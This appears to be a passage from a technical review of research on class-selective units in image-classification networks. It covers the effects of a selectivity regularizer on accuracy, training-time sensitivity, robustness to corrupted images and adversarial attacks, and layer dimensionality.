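The description fits ResNet20 best. Its selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no detectable loss of accuracy, whereas even the smallest push toward higher selectivity reduced accuracy. VGG16 is similar, although lowering its selectivity reduced accuracy slightly. In both networks, selectivity can move much further below its natural level than above it before accuracy drops much.

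The idea of an edge fits ResNet18 less well. If accuracy improves when selectivity falls from 0.35 to 0.22, then ordinary training has already gone past the best level. A smooth curve that peaks somewhere near 0.22, with no edge, predicts what Leavitt and Morcos found around α = 0, which is a small gain in accuracy when selectivity is lowered and a small loss when it is raised, both beginning at the smallest α.

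The drop is not very steep near α = 0 either. ResNet18 was 6 points less accurate at α = 2 than at α = −2, where it still beat its baseline, so its loss from baseline at α = 2 was less than 6 points. By α = 5 the loss was about 26 points. If there is a sharp drop, it occurs between α = 2 and α = 5, far from ordinary training.

How abrupt the change in accuracy looks also depends on whether it is plotted against α or selectivity, because the same α changes selectivity by different amounts in each direction and in different networks. In VGG16, mean selectivity rises from 0.35 to roughly 0.8 across the plotted runs with α up to 1, while accuracy falls from about 90% to about 85%. That drop looks abrupt when plotted against α, but it amounts to about 1 point for each 0.1 increase in selectivity. ResNet18 gained accuracy at a slightly faster rate as its selectivity fell to 0.22, about 1.6 points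 for each 0.1 decrease.

Ranadive and colleagues found that raising or lowering selectivity on ImageNet could harm learning, and concluded that a network learns roughly the "right" amount by itself. This conflicts with the claim that naturally learned selectivity can hold a network back, but less than it seems to. The harm from lowering selectivity on ImageNet came at α = −5 and below, and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet also got worse at α = −5. In the range where ResNet18 gained, from −0.1 to −2.5, they tested only α = −1, which made little difference. They applied positive α only for the first epoch or the first four, and it always hurt accuracy, as it had in ResNet18.

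## Does it matter where in the network and when in training selectivity is changed?

In the experiments described so far, the regularizer mostly acted on every hidden layer throughout training. Leavitt and Morcos also tried it on only a few layers, and Ranadive and colleagues switched it on and off at different points in training. Both location and timing matter. The regularizer does more harm in late layers than in early ones, and on ImageNet a strong penalty on selectivity hurt accuracy only if it was on during the first epoch. The ImageNet result seems to conflict with the 2021 experiments, in which networks did well with a moderate penalty from the start.

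### Early layers and late layers

Leavitt and Morcos again trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, this time applying the regularizer to only the first three layers or only the last three. They varied α from −5 to 5.

| Layers regularized | Lowering selectivity in ResNet18 | Lowering selectivity in ResNet20 | Raising selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Small gain | Little or no change | Immediate loss in both networks; about 2 or 3 points in ResNet18 at α = 5 |
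| Last three | Gain of under half a point at α = −0.2, gone by α = −0.4 | Loss of up to about 1 point | Immediate loss in both networks; ResNet18 down to roughly 10% accuracy at α = 5 |

They write that restricting the regularizer reproduced much of its effect on accuracy, but it reproduced the direction of the effect better than its size. ResNet18 peaked at about 52% with a penalty on the first three layers and at 53.60% with a penalty on the whole network, so most of the 2-point gain required penalizing more than the early layers.

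The narrow range that helped in the last three layers is partly an artefact of how α works. If the program averages selectivity over only the regularized layers, each layer counts for a third of the term when three are regularized, but only a seventeenth when all 17 of ResNet18's layers are. The same α then regularizes each of the three layers nearly six times as strongly, so α = −0.2 on three layers is about as strong per layer as α = −1.1 on all of them, which is close to the whole-network optimum.

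Comparing the first three layers with the last three is fairer, because both sets of runs regularize three layers. Regularizing the late layers reduced accuracy more, whether it raised or lowered selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. After ordinary training, mean selectivity in ResNet18 was roughly 0.25 in the first three layers and 0.4 in the last three, so a strong penalty has more selectivity to remove in the late layers.

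The design of a ResNet suggests why its last layers need some selectivity. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the final hidden layer's channel averages, the same averages used to compute the selectivity index. If every channel had the same mean for every class, so would every weighted sum, and the scores could hardly separate the classes. For example, no weighted sum of the two on-off units described earlier identifies the class, so an output layer could not determine the class from them directly. An earlier layer can use a code like this because the layers after it can decode it.

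When selectivity was raised in the last layers, accuracy dropped immediately in both networks and collapsed at large α. Leavitt and Morcos had thought this could help, since the output layer has to be class-selective anyway. By contrast, ResNet18's first three layers reached a mean selectivity of about 0.9 with a loss of only a few points of accuracy. With 200 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them and to nothing else has a selectivity of 0.91, and 64 such channels can carry a good deal of information about which class is present.

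### How selectivity rises and falls during training

Ranadive and colleagues instead asked when selectivity appears. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the selectivity index on the 50,000 validation images after every epoch. Apart from a few layers at the input, ResNet-50 consists of four blocks of layers, called modules, which they number 4 to 7 from input to output.

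Selectivity climbed steeply in every module during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6, it then fell for three to five epochs and drifted slowly towards a stable level, while module 7 stayed highly selective throughout. Selectivity settled at about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. The researchers had expected it to climb quickly and level off, as accuracy does.

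To see how early selectivity rises, they also saved a network every 1,000 minibatches of 128 images, or ten times per epoch. Selectivity had risen in all four modules after 2,000 minibatches, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch, and it peaked within the first few thousand minibatches. They describe the selectivity that remains in the early and intermediate modules of a trained network as a "vestige" of this brief phase.

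In ResNet18 and ResNet34 trained on ImageNet, the early rise in selectivity appeared only in modules 6 and 7, although all the modules ended at about the same levels as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the rise is smaller in these networks because they have fewer layers and far fewer channels (64 per layer in module 4, compared with 256 in ResNet-50).

*IRIS* (2026) reports a partly similar history for orientation selectivity, a unit's preference for edges at a particular angle. It follows one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, across training checkpoints. The early layers were the most orientation-selective and became so very early in training, while the deeper layers gradually lost orientation selectivity. Some kinds of selectivity therefore also fell during training in some layers of a very different kind of network. The evidence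 is only observational, though, and orientation selectivity is a much simpler property than class selectivity.

### Do selective units matter more early in training?

Ranadive and colleagues next used ablation at different epochs. They progressively set the channels of one module at a time to zero, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and measured accuracy as they removed more channels. A network is much less accurate after one epoch than at the end of training, so they rescaled accuracy at each epoch to run from 0 to 100. They then summed the rescaled accuracy over all removals to get the area under the curve, which is small when accuracy drops sharply after few removals.

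In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the early epochs than later. The effect was strongest in module 6 and unclear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every epoch, which suggests that the change over time is related to selective units in particular.

But in all three modules, removing random channels did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective ones, even when the selective ones mattered most. Module 7 was the only one where removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones, and this held throughout training.

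The trend could also arise from how much channels differ in selectivity. When selectivity is high across a whole module, the most selective channels differ less from the rest, so removing them first is closer to removing channels at random. As selectivity falls, the ranking separates the channels more clearly, so the effects of the two kinds of removal could differ more even if selective units play the same role in the network. The ablation results therefore only weakly support the idea that early selectivity is useful.

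### Are early selective units a shortcut?

Ranadive and colleagues suspected that layers near the input become class-selective, even though later layers could separate the classes, because the whole network behaves almost like a linear function at the start of training. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so every layer would be learning much the same crude solution. Skip connections would carry class-selective signals from the early layers almost unchanged to later layers, which could then use them.

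To look for this, they measured how similar the layers' activity was, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The method first describes each layer by how it relates pairs of images. Take a table X with one row per image and one column per unit, and subtract each unit's average. The entry Kᵢⱼ of the matrix K = XXᵀ is then large if the layer responds to images i and j in similar ways. With K for one layer and L for another,

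CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. A value of 1 means that the two layers relate the images to each other in the same way, even if different units do the work, and 0 means that the two patterns have nothing in common.

Suppose that each layer has only one unit, so that CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' responses. There are three images, two of cats and one of a ship. The early unit responds 4, 4 and 1, and the late unit responds 4, 2 and 0. Subtracting each unit's average gives 1, 1, −2 and 2, 0, −2, so CKA is 36/48, or 0.75. Both units respond more to the cats than to the ship, but only the late one responds differently to the two cats.

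Across six copies of ResNet-50, module 4's CKA with module 7 and with the output layer was high in the first few epochs, then dropped and stayed low for the rest of training. Other pairs of modules followed the same trend. After the drop, module 4 was most similar to module 5, less similar to module 6 and least similar to module 7, as expected if each module transforms the signal a little further.

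Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the network is nearly linear early in training, and speculate that its selective units are part of a quick shortcut solution. CKA can't confirm either claim. High similarity shows that the later modules have not yet changed the signal much, which skip connections alone could produce whether or not the rest of the network is linear. A direct test of linearity could measure how well a linear function of the pixels predicts the network's outputs after one epoch. All the networks in the study have skip connections, so it doesn't show whether a network without them, such as VGG16, goes through the same phase.

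Robinson (2025) offers some indirect support for the shortcut idea, which requires that units can specialise without nonlinearity. He found that units whose activity helps to predict recordings from real brains can emerge in layers with no nonlinear activation function. Whether they emerged depended on how the network was trained, and not strictly on its architecture. The support is indirect because these brain-like units need not be class-selective.

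### Turning the penalty on at different epochs

In the central experiment of their 2023 paper, Ranadive and colleagues changed selectivity directly by training ResNet-50 with the regularizer (α = −20) on modules 4, 5 and 6 only. They left out module 7 because they already knew that selectivity matters there. Five networks had the regularizer from epoch 0 (before any training), five had it from epoch 5 (just after selectivity peaked), and five never had it.

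With the penalty on from epoch 0, the peak in selectivity never appeared, and accuracy on both the training and validation images stayed well below that of ordinary training. With the penalty on from epoch 5, the networks did almost as well as those with no penalty, even though their selectivity dropped visibly once the penalty began. The paper plots these accuracies without giving percentages, so the drop in accuracy is hard to quantify.

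Further runs located the sensitive period more precisely and varied the strength of the penalty:

- Networks that got the penalty from epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 all performed about as well as those without it. Only a start at epoch 0 did harm.
- At α = −1 the starting epoch made little difference. At α = −5 the networks penalised from epoch 0 did worse than those penalised from epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 the gap was large.
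- In a longer run of 60 epochs at α = −20, the network penalised from epoch 0 never caught up.
- A network that had the penalty for only the first four epochs did catch up, at around epoch 20.
- ResNet18 and ResNet34 at α = −20 also did worse with a start at epoch 0 than with a start at epoch 5.

Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that class-selective units in early and intermediate layers are necessary during a critical period at the beginning of training. In the runs, networks that first trained for an epoch without the penalty could reach a solution with low selectivity and nearly normal accuracy. Networks penalised from epoch 0 had the same loss function for all the remaining epochs but did not find that solution. So the early penalty made a good solution harder to reach.

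But "critical" is a strong word for this period, because the network recovers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto, whose work on critical periods the 2023 paper cites, found that blurring the training images for long enough at the start left a network permanently less accurate. In the 2023 paper, a network trained with the penalty for four epochs regained the lost accuracy, although that took until around epoch 20.

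It is also unclear whether the lack of selectivity itself harmed the network. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). Any penalty of that size might disrupt the first epoch. The penalty is just as strong at epoch 5, but by then the network has useful features, and it may be able to lower its selectivity index with little harm to them, for example by adding a constant to each unit's activity.

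Another reason for doubt is that most classes in an ImageNet minibatch appear only once, so the penalty applies to any large difference in a unit's response between images. A network that can't respond differently to different images has trouble learning anything. A comparison run with shuffled labels would show how much of the damage has to do with classes.

The smaller networks also give reason to doubt that the early peak in selectivity explains why an early penalty does harm. ResNet18 and ResNet34 had no early peak in modules 4 and 5, yet an early penalty still hurt them. They did have one in module 6, which could be the cause, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the three modules.

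To find out how the early penalty does its damage, Ranadive and colleagues counted how often each network predicted each class on the validation images, then averaged the counts for the five classes it predicted most. A balanced classifier would predict each class 50 times. In the first few epochs, networks with less selective units concentrated their predictions on a few classes more than ordinary networks did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Networks with extra selectivity did the same, and in both cases the effect faded after a few epochs. The researchers take this as evidence that changing selectivity disrupts learning, and suggest that a network without selective units struggles at first and overfits to a few classes. The imbalance could equally be a symptom of poor learning, since a classifier that has learned little tends to predict a few classes repeatedly. The results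 also come from only two networks.

Increasing selectivity early in training did not help, as the previous section reported, though it might have if early selectivity were a useful shortcut. The strongest settings (α = 10 and 20 on modules 4 to 6 for four epochs) drove selectivity close to 1 and made the networks much worse. Even α = 1 for a single epoch reduced accuracy when applied to all four modules. This fits the claim that ordinary training produces roughly the right amount of selectivity, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that any strong disturbance at the start of training does harm.

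Timing matters for ordinary regularizers too. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which weight decay and data augmentation had their largest effect on generalization early in training, with diminishing returns afterwards. In an experiment cited by the 2023 paper, adding these regularizers after the early phase made little difference. The late penalty on selectivity may therefore have been harmless because late interventions generally do little, rather than because of anything specific to selective units.

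### Why the 2021 experiments look different

Leavitt and Morcos applied their selectivity penalty from the first step onward. ResNet18's accuracy improved, and ResNet20 had no detectable loss of accuracy until its selectivity had fallen about threefold. If selective units are essential in the first epoch, both networks should have lost accuracy. The set-ups differ in several ways at once. The numbers of steps below are calculated from the dataset and minibatch sizes.

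| | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 90,000 | 45,000 | About 1.28 million |
| Classes | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Minibatch | 4,096 | 256 | 256 |
| Training steps per epoch | 22 | 176 | About 5,000 |
| Epochs in the regularized runs | 90 | 200 | Mostly 20 |
| Layers regularized | All hidden layers | All hidden layers | Modules 4 to 6 |
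| Strongest penalty from the start with no detectable loss | α = −3 | α = −0.7 | α = −1, with a loss at −5 |

The last row resolves much of the conflict. Neither study found a penalty of α = −5 or stronger to be harmless when applied from the first step. A mild penalty from the start was tolerable on all three datasets. At α = −1, the ImageNet networks did fine, as ResNet18 had, though ResNet20 had a small loss.

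Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that networks tolerate a much stronger penalty if it starts late in training. They contrast their success at α = −20 with the earlier finding that scales beyond a range of −1 to −5 did significant harm. But they also spared module 7, so some of the tolerance at α = −20 must come from the choice of layers. The restricted runs on Tiny ImageNet showed that late layers suffer most, and Ranadive and colleagues themselves note that leaving module 7 alone allows larger values of α without ruining accuracy.

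How long the "early" part of training lasts depends on the dataset and on whether it is measured in images or steps. One ImageNet epoch contains as many images as about 14 epochs of Tiny ImageNet or 28 of CIFAR-10. By that measure, the penalty in the 2021 runs covered more than the equivalent of the sensitive first ImageNet epoch in both networks. Measured in steps, it did so only in ResNet20, which trained for about 35,000 steps. ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet for only about 2,000 steps, fewer than half as many as ResNet-50 takes in its first ImageNet epoch. At moderate values of α, the penalty harmed neither network, which is some evidence against the idea that networks in general need early selectivity. Networks may still need it on a harder task, because with 1,000 classes and full-size photographs the classification signal may be too weak at first to compete with an extra penalty.

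Leavitt and Morcos varied the timing once, in one of their checks for the lock-in of preferred classes mentioned earlier. They repeated the experiments with a warm-up that raised α linearly from zero to its full value over the first five epochs. The results for lowering selectivity hardly changed, and ResNet18 still gained accuracy while ResNet20 still lost very little.

This is a poor test of the 2023 claim. Five epochs are only about 110 steps on Tiny ImageNet and 880 on CIFAR-10, much less than one epoch on ImageNet. The penalty had also reached a fifth of its full strength after the first epoch. The warm-up runs went no further than α = −5, where Ranadive and colleagues had only begun to see a difference between an early and a late start.

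When the regularizer was warmed up to raise selectivity, accuracy still fell in both networks, but Leavitt and Morcos report that it fell slightly less than with a constant α. They attribute part of the usual loss to the regularizer forcing the network into poor solutions early in training. Units getting stuck with an early preferred class explains little of the loss, since practically every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training, whatever the value of α. In ResNet18, units switched less often from α = 0.3 upward, but at α = 0.1 and 0.2 they switched about as often as in ordinary training, and the networks were already less accurate. ResNet20 showed no clear relationship between α and the number of switches.

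## How does selectivity affect robustness to corrupted images and to attacks?

In their robustness paper, Leavitt and Morcos tested networks regularized to have more or less class-selective units. Lowering selectivity made networks better at classifying images with blur, noise and similar damage, while raising it made them better at withstanding attacks, in which someone alters an image to fool the network. The result for damaged images is fairly solid, at least for small images, but the result for attacks is much less reliable because the attacks were probably far weaker than the paper's stated limit implies.

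### Corrupted images

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich developed test sets of images altered by programs to imitate common kinds of damage, such as camera noise, motion blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. CIFAR10C, the CIFAR-10 version, has 19 corruptions, and Tiny ImageNetC has 15. Each corruption has five severities, so a network classifies 95 or 75 damaged versions of every test image. Leavitt and Morcos averaged accuracy over all of them, which is the usual measure of average-case robustness.

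After ordinary training, ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted images correctly. Training with α = −2, which lowers selectivity, raised this to 17%, about a quarter more. Both figures are far below its accuracy of about 52% on clean images but well above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20.

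The ResNet20 count is the least convincing. If lowering selectivity had no effect and the corruptions were independent, 14 or more of the 19 would favour low selectivity about 3% of the time. The real probability is higher, because several corruptions are variants of noise or blur and their results tend to rise and fall together.

ResNet18 also does slightly better on clean images when its selectivity is lower, and a better classifier usually does better on corrupted images too. Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones, and networks with low selectivity still did better. A rough calculation with the clean accuracies from their 2021 paper agrees. The ordinary ResNet18 gets 13.5% on corrupted images and 51.6% on clean ones, a ratio of about 26%. The one at α = −2 gets 17% on corrupted images, and no ResNet18 averaged more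 than 53.6% on clean ones, so its ratio is at least about 32%. If its accuracy on corrupted images had risen only in proportion to its clean accuracy, it would have reached about 14%.

The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy becomes misleading at large positive α, where networks barely classify anything. A network with 1% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% on corrupted ones keeps 80% of its accuracy, so it looks three times as robust as the ordinary ResNet18. But its accuracy can hardly fall below the 0.5% that guessing gives. If the ratio recovers at the highest values of α, that is therefore not evidence that very selective networks resist corruption.

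Leavitt and Morcos also used ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs collected because a standard classifier got them wrong. Changing selectivity had no effect on these images. They are difficult because of things like unusual backgrounds or odd viewing angles, rather than damage. Most ordinary networks also score close to zero on them, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

### How the attacks work

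An attacker with full access to a network can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would change the loss. This is the same gradient calculation as in training, applied to the image instead of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

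Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. After each step it recalculates the gradient and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD is usually the stronger attack, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to how the loss changes further away.

Such small changes do so much damage because they all push the loss in the same direction. Suppose a network has n input values that each affect the loss equally strongly. An attack that moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the loss in proportion to n × ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with √n × ε. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values, so an attack would have roughly √12,288 ≈ 111 times the effect of random noise of equal size. Real networks are not linear and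 do not weigh all pixels equally, but the comparison shows why a network can be robust to noise and still be easy to attack.

### What the attacks found

Under both FGSM and PGD, networks with higher selectivity were more accurate once the perturbation was strong enough. Less selective networks were more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster as the attack got stronger. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but it contradicts the heading above it, the abstract and the plotted curves, so it is almost certainly a writing error.

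Leavitt and Morcos supported this by measuring the size of the input-output Jacobian, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each of the network's outputs changes when each input value changes slightly. If its entries are small, small changes to the image have little effect on the outputs, so an attacker should need a bigger change to alter the network's answer. The more selective networks had smaller Jacobians.

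Suppose a toy network has two input values and two classes, cats and dogs. Its Jacobian has the row (3, −2) for cats and (−1, 2) for dogs, so the cat score minus the dog score changes at the rates (4, −4). If cats lead by 1, an attacker can erase the lead by lowering the first value and raising the second by 0.125 each, because 0.125 × (4 + 4) = 1. A second network that gives the same scores divided by ten has a Jacobian ten times smaller, but the lead is also ten times smaller, so the same change erases it and the two networks are equally easy to fool.

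A small Jacobian is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the gaps between a network's outputs haven't shrunk too. They may well have shrunk here, because highly selective networks are less accurate and could easily be less confident in their predictions. A similar problem arises if the outputs are probabilities, because a network that gives nearly the same probabilities for every image also has a Jacobian close to zero.

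Accuracy under attack has a similar weakness when it is very low. A classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, while a strong enough attack can push an accurate ordinary network well below that. When accuracy is this low, a more selective network could therefore score higher because it responds less to its input in general, which is not what robustness usually means.

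### How strong were the attacks?

Leavitt and Morcos give a PGD step size of 0.0001 and a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 40 such steps move a pixel by at most 0.004, which is about one sixteenth of the budget, or one of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary digital image. An attack would need about 627 steps to use the whole budget.

Rescaling the pixels doesn't let the attack reach its budget. Researchers often divide pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.25 for these datasets, before feeding them to a network. If the step size and the budget both apply to the rescaled values, both shrink by the same factor when converted back to brightness. The attack's forty steps then add up to about a quarter of one brightness level, against a budget of four levels.

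A random starting point would not help much either. PGD often begins by changing each pixel by a random amount within the budget, which could be as much as 16 brightness steps. But the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. By the calculation above, a random start within the full budget does about as much harm to a Tiny ImageNet picture as a directed change of less than a tenth of a brightness step. The 40 steps that follow would still cause nearly all the harm.

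For comparison, a common recipe for adversarial training takes ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Those steps total 20/255, enough to move a pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other. So unless the PGD tests used many hundreds of steps, they show only that selective networks do better against very small perturbations. That still matters, because a change of one brightness step is invisible to people and can make an ordinary network much less accurate. But this result is little evidence of robustness to the larger perturbations that researchers normally test.

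FGSM avoids this problem because it applies the whole of ε in one step. But the gradient describes the loss only very close to the original image, so a single large step may miss the changes that would do the most harm.

### What a standard evaluation now requires

An attack can only give an upper limit on a network's robustness, because when it finds no altered image that the network gets wrong, a better attack might still find one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who publicly rank networks by robustness in *RobustBench*, warn that a badly chosen step size or number of steps in the attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

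Their ranking uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another, each on the images that the previous ones failed to change successfully:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and increases the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss based on the gaps between the network's scores, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant;
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that turns the answer into a chosen wrong class;
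- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only tries out changes and keeps those that work.

The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result looks unreliable, and in those cases Croce and colleagues add attacks designed for that network.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under AutoAttack. In its comparison, networks trained with four standard variants of adversarial training classified 52% to 56% of images correctly under attack. They also classified about 76% of corrupted images correctly, with a difference of less than 1 point between variants. The networks that resisted attacks better were therefore not noticeably worse on corrupted images. Because all four were adversarially trained, the comparison can't show what changing selectivity does, but it suggests that the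 trade-off Leavitt and Morcos found doesn't always hold.

### Could the gradients be misleading?

Attacks that follow gradients fail if the gradients carry no useful information, even when the network is easy to fool. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern for highly selective networks, because many of their units output zero for most images, and a ReLU passes no gradient back where its output is zero. If every path from a pixel to the output passes through such a unit, the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero and FGSM does not change it. A somewhat larger change to the pixel might still activate one of those units and alter the network's answer.

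Croce and colleagues describe a case that looks similar, a network proposed by Xiao and colleagues that silences all but the most active units in each layer. It kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, a sign that something was wrong. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, less than a classifier would get on CIFAR-10 by always giving the same answer. Networks with a selectivity regularizer use ordinary ReLUs and silence units less abruptly, so they may not share the problem, but the case shows how much apparent robustness can come from inactive units.

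Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking. They generated altered images with ordinary networks (α = 0), showed them to the regularized networks, and kept their conclusion. This kind of transfer test is sound in principle, because an ordinary network's gradients work normally and an image that fools one network often fools another.

Altered images, however, transfer best between similar networks, and a network trained at α = 0 resembles another ordinary network more than it resembles one trained to a selectivity of 0.8. The transferred attack would then be weaker against the highly selective network, which would look more robust even if an attack made specifically for it would succeed easily. The test uses images from only one source, so it can't distinguish real robustness from poor transfer. Generating images at every value of α and testing them at every other value would be more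 informative. If high selectivity really protects a network, that network should also withstand images from other highly selective networks.

Square Attack would be a simpler check still, as it doesn't need gradients. The regularized networks also meet the ranking's entry conditions, except for any with so many dead units that their gradients vanish. They always give the same output for the same image and run no search while classifying. AutoAttack should therefore work on them without modification, and a plot of accuracy against the attack budget would show whether the advantage of high selectivity lasts beyond one brightness step.

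### Training for robustness and measuring selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether making networks more robust changes their selectivity. They trained networks with methods that improve robustness, without a selectivity regularizer, and then measured their selectivity.

For corruptions they used AugMix, the strong data augmentation mentioned earlier, which lowered selectivity about as much as a mild penalty does. For attacks they used PGD training, which generates altered images throughout training and teaches the network to classify those. In mathematical terms, ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss, while adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst:

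minimise over θ: the average over images of [ the largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) with no pixel of δ above ε ]

Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is the attacker's change to the image. PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and training then updates the weights as usual. Training this way raised selectivity.

Both results match the pattern from the regularizer. AugMix makes networks better on corrupted images and less selective, and PGD training makes them better under attack and more selective. The second set of experiments varied the training method, so it shows only that the method affects selectivity. It doesn't show that robustness and selectivity cause each other, because nobody can adjust robustness directly and leave the rest of the network as it was.

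AugMix also changes the pictures a network learns from, adds a second penalty to the loss and makes the training set harder to memorise. PGD training changes even more, usually lowering accuracy on clean images by several points and pushing the network towards features that small pixel changes cannot disturb. Any of these changes might affect selectivity for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, if PGD training makes more units silent for more images, the selectivity index would go up even if those units did nothing to protect the network.

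If lower selectivity explained most of AugMix's benefit, a penalty of α = −0.1 or −0.2, which lowers selectivity about as much, should bring a similar gain on corrupted images. A much smaller gain would mean that AugMix works mainly by other means. One could also run PGD training with a negative α strong enough to hold selectivity at its ordinary level. If the network were still just as hard to attack, the rise in selectivity would be a side effect of PGD training.

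### Shared features in adversarially trained networks

More recent work on adversarial training complicates the idea that class-specific units protect a network. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. They measured how much the network relies on the same features to recognise different classes, rather than using the selectivity index.

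Their measure uses the final hidden layer, where each unit's activity multiplied by its weight for a class is that unit's contribution to the class's score. Wei and colleagues averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class, which gives one list of numbers per class. They calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of classes, which is 1 if the two classes use the same units in the same proportions and 0 if they share no units.

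Suppose a network has three units, for wheels, car roofs and cargo beds. Their contributions are 4, 3 and 0 for cars and 4, 0 and 3 for trucks, so the similarity is 0.64. If the contribution of the wheels falls to 1 for both classes, the similarity drops to 0.1. The network now distinguishes cars from trucks almost entirely by the parts they don't share.

Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 108. Similarity between classes grew until then but was much lower by the end of training. Accuracy on attacked test images had also fallen, although accuracy on attacked *training* images was still improving, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

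They explain this through the loss. The wheel unit raises the truck score of a car picture, which slightly increases the cross-entropy because the label puts all the probability on "car". Early in training, this increase is small compared with the benefit of telling cars from birds and frogs. Once the loss on the training images is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, and it also memorises the training images. On new images, the wheels would still have helped rule out the other eight classes, so accuracy under attack declines.

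Labels that spread some probability over similar classes should reduce the pressure on a network to drop features that classes share. Wei and colleagues found that when a second network supplied such labels, the similarity between classes hardly changed from the best epoch to the last. They also cite earlier work in which this kind of training raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

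The evidence is a correlation across stages of training, and robust overfitting brings other changes, especially memorisation. Still, it is some evidence against the claim that more class selectivity means better protection against attacks, since the adversarially trained network was most robust when it relied most on features that several classes share.

The two findings could both be true. In CIFAR-10, a wheel unit that responds equally to cars and trucks and to nothing else has a selectivity index of 0.8, while a unit that responds only to cars has an index of 1. PGD training might produce many units like the wheel unit, giving the network a higher average index than ordinary training does. The network might then lose robustness late in training as its units narrow to a single class. Leavitt and Morcos compared only finished networks, so their results can't show whether this happens. Measuring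 the index and the similarity between classes at every epoch of adversarial training would test it.

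## Does dimensionality explain the robustness trade-off?

Leavitt and Morcos use dimensionality, the share of a layer's possible directions of variation that its activity uses, to explain why lowering selectivity helps networks on corrupted images but seems to hurt them under attack. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they changed only selectivity. Researchers who changed dimensionality more directly sometimes made networks harder to attack by lowering it and sometimes by raising it.

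### How to count a layer's dimensions

A layer with five units produces five numbers for each image, so each image is a point in a five-dimensional space. If the units always rise and fall together, the points lie on a line and one number per image is enough to describe the layer's activity, whereas five are needed if the units vary independently. Principal component analysis (PCA) handles the cases in between. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on, until there are as many of these directions, called components, as units.

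Leavitt and Morcos ran PCA on each layer's activity for the clean test images. They counted the components needed to explain 95% of the total variance and divided by the number of units. Here are two hypothetical five-unit layers, each with a total variance of 20.

| Variance of each component | Running share of the total | Components for 95% | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 50%, 75%, 90%, 95%, 100% | 4 | 0.8 |
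| 17, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 85%, 95%, 97.5%, 99%, 100% | 2 | 0.4 |

The 95% cut-off is arbitrary. With a cut-off of 90% the two layers score 0.6 and 0.4, and with 99% they score 1 and 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos repeated their analysis at 90% and 99% and reached the same conclusions.

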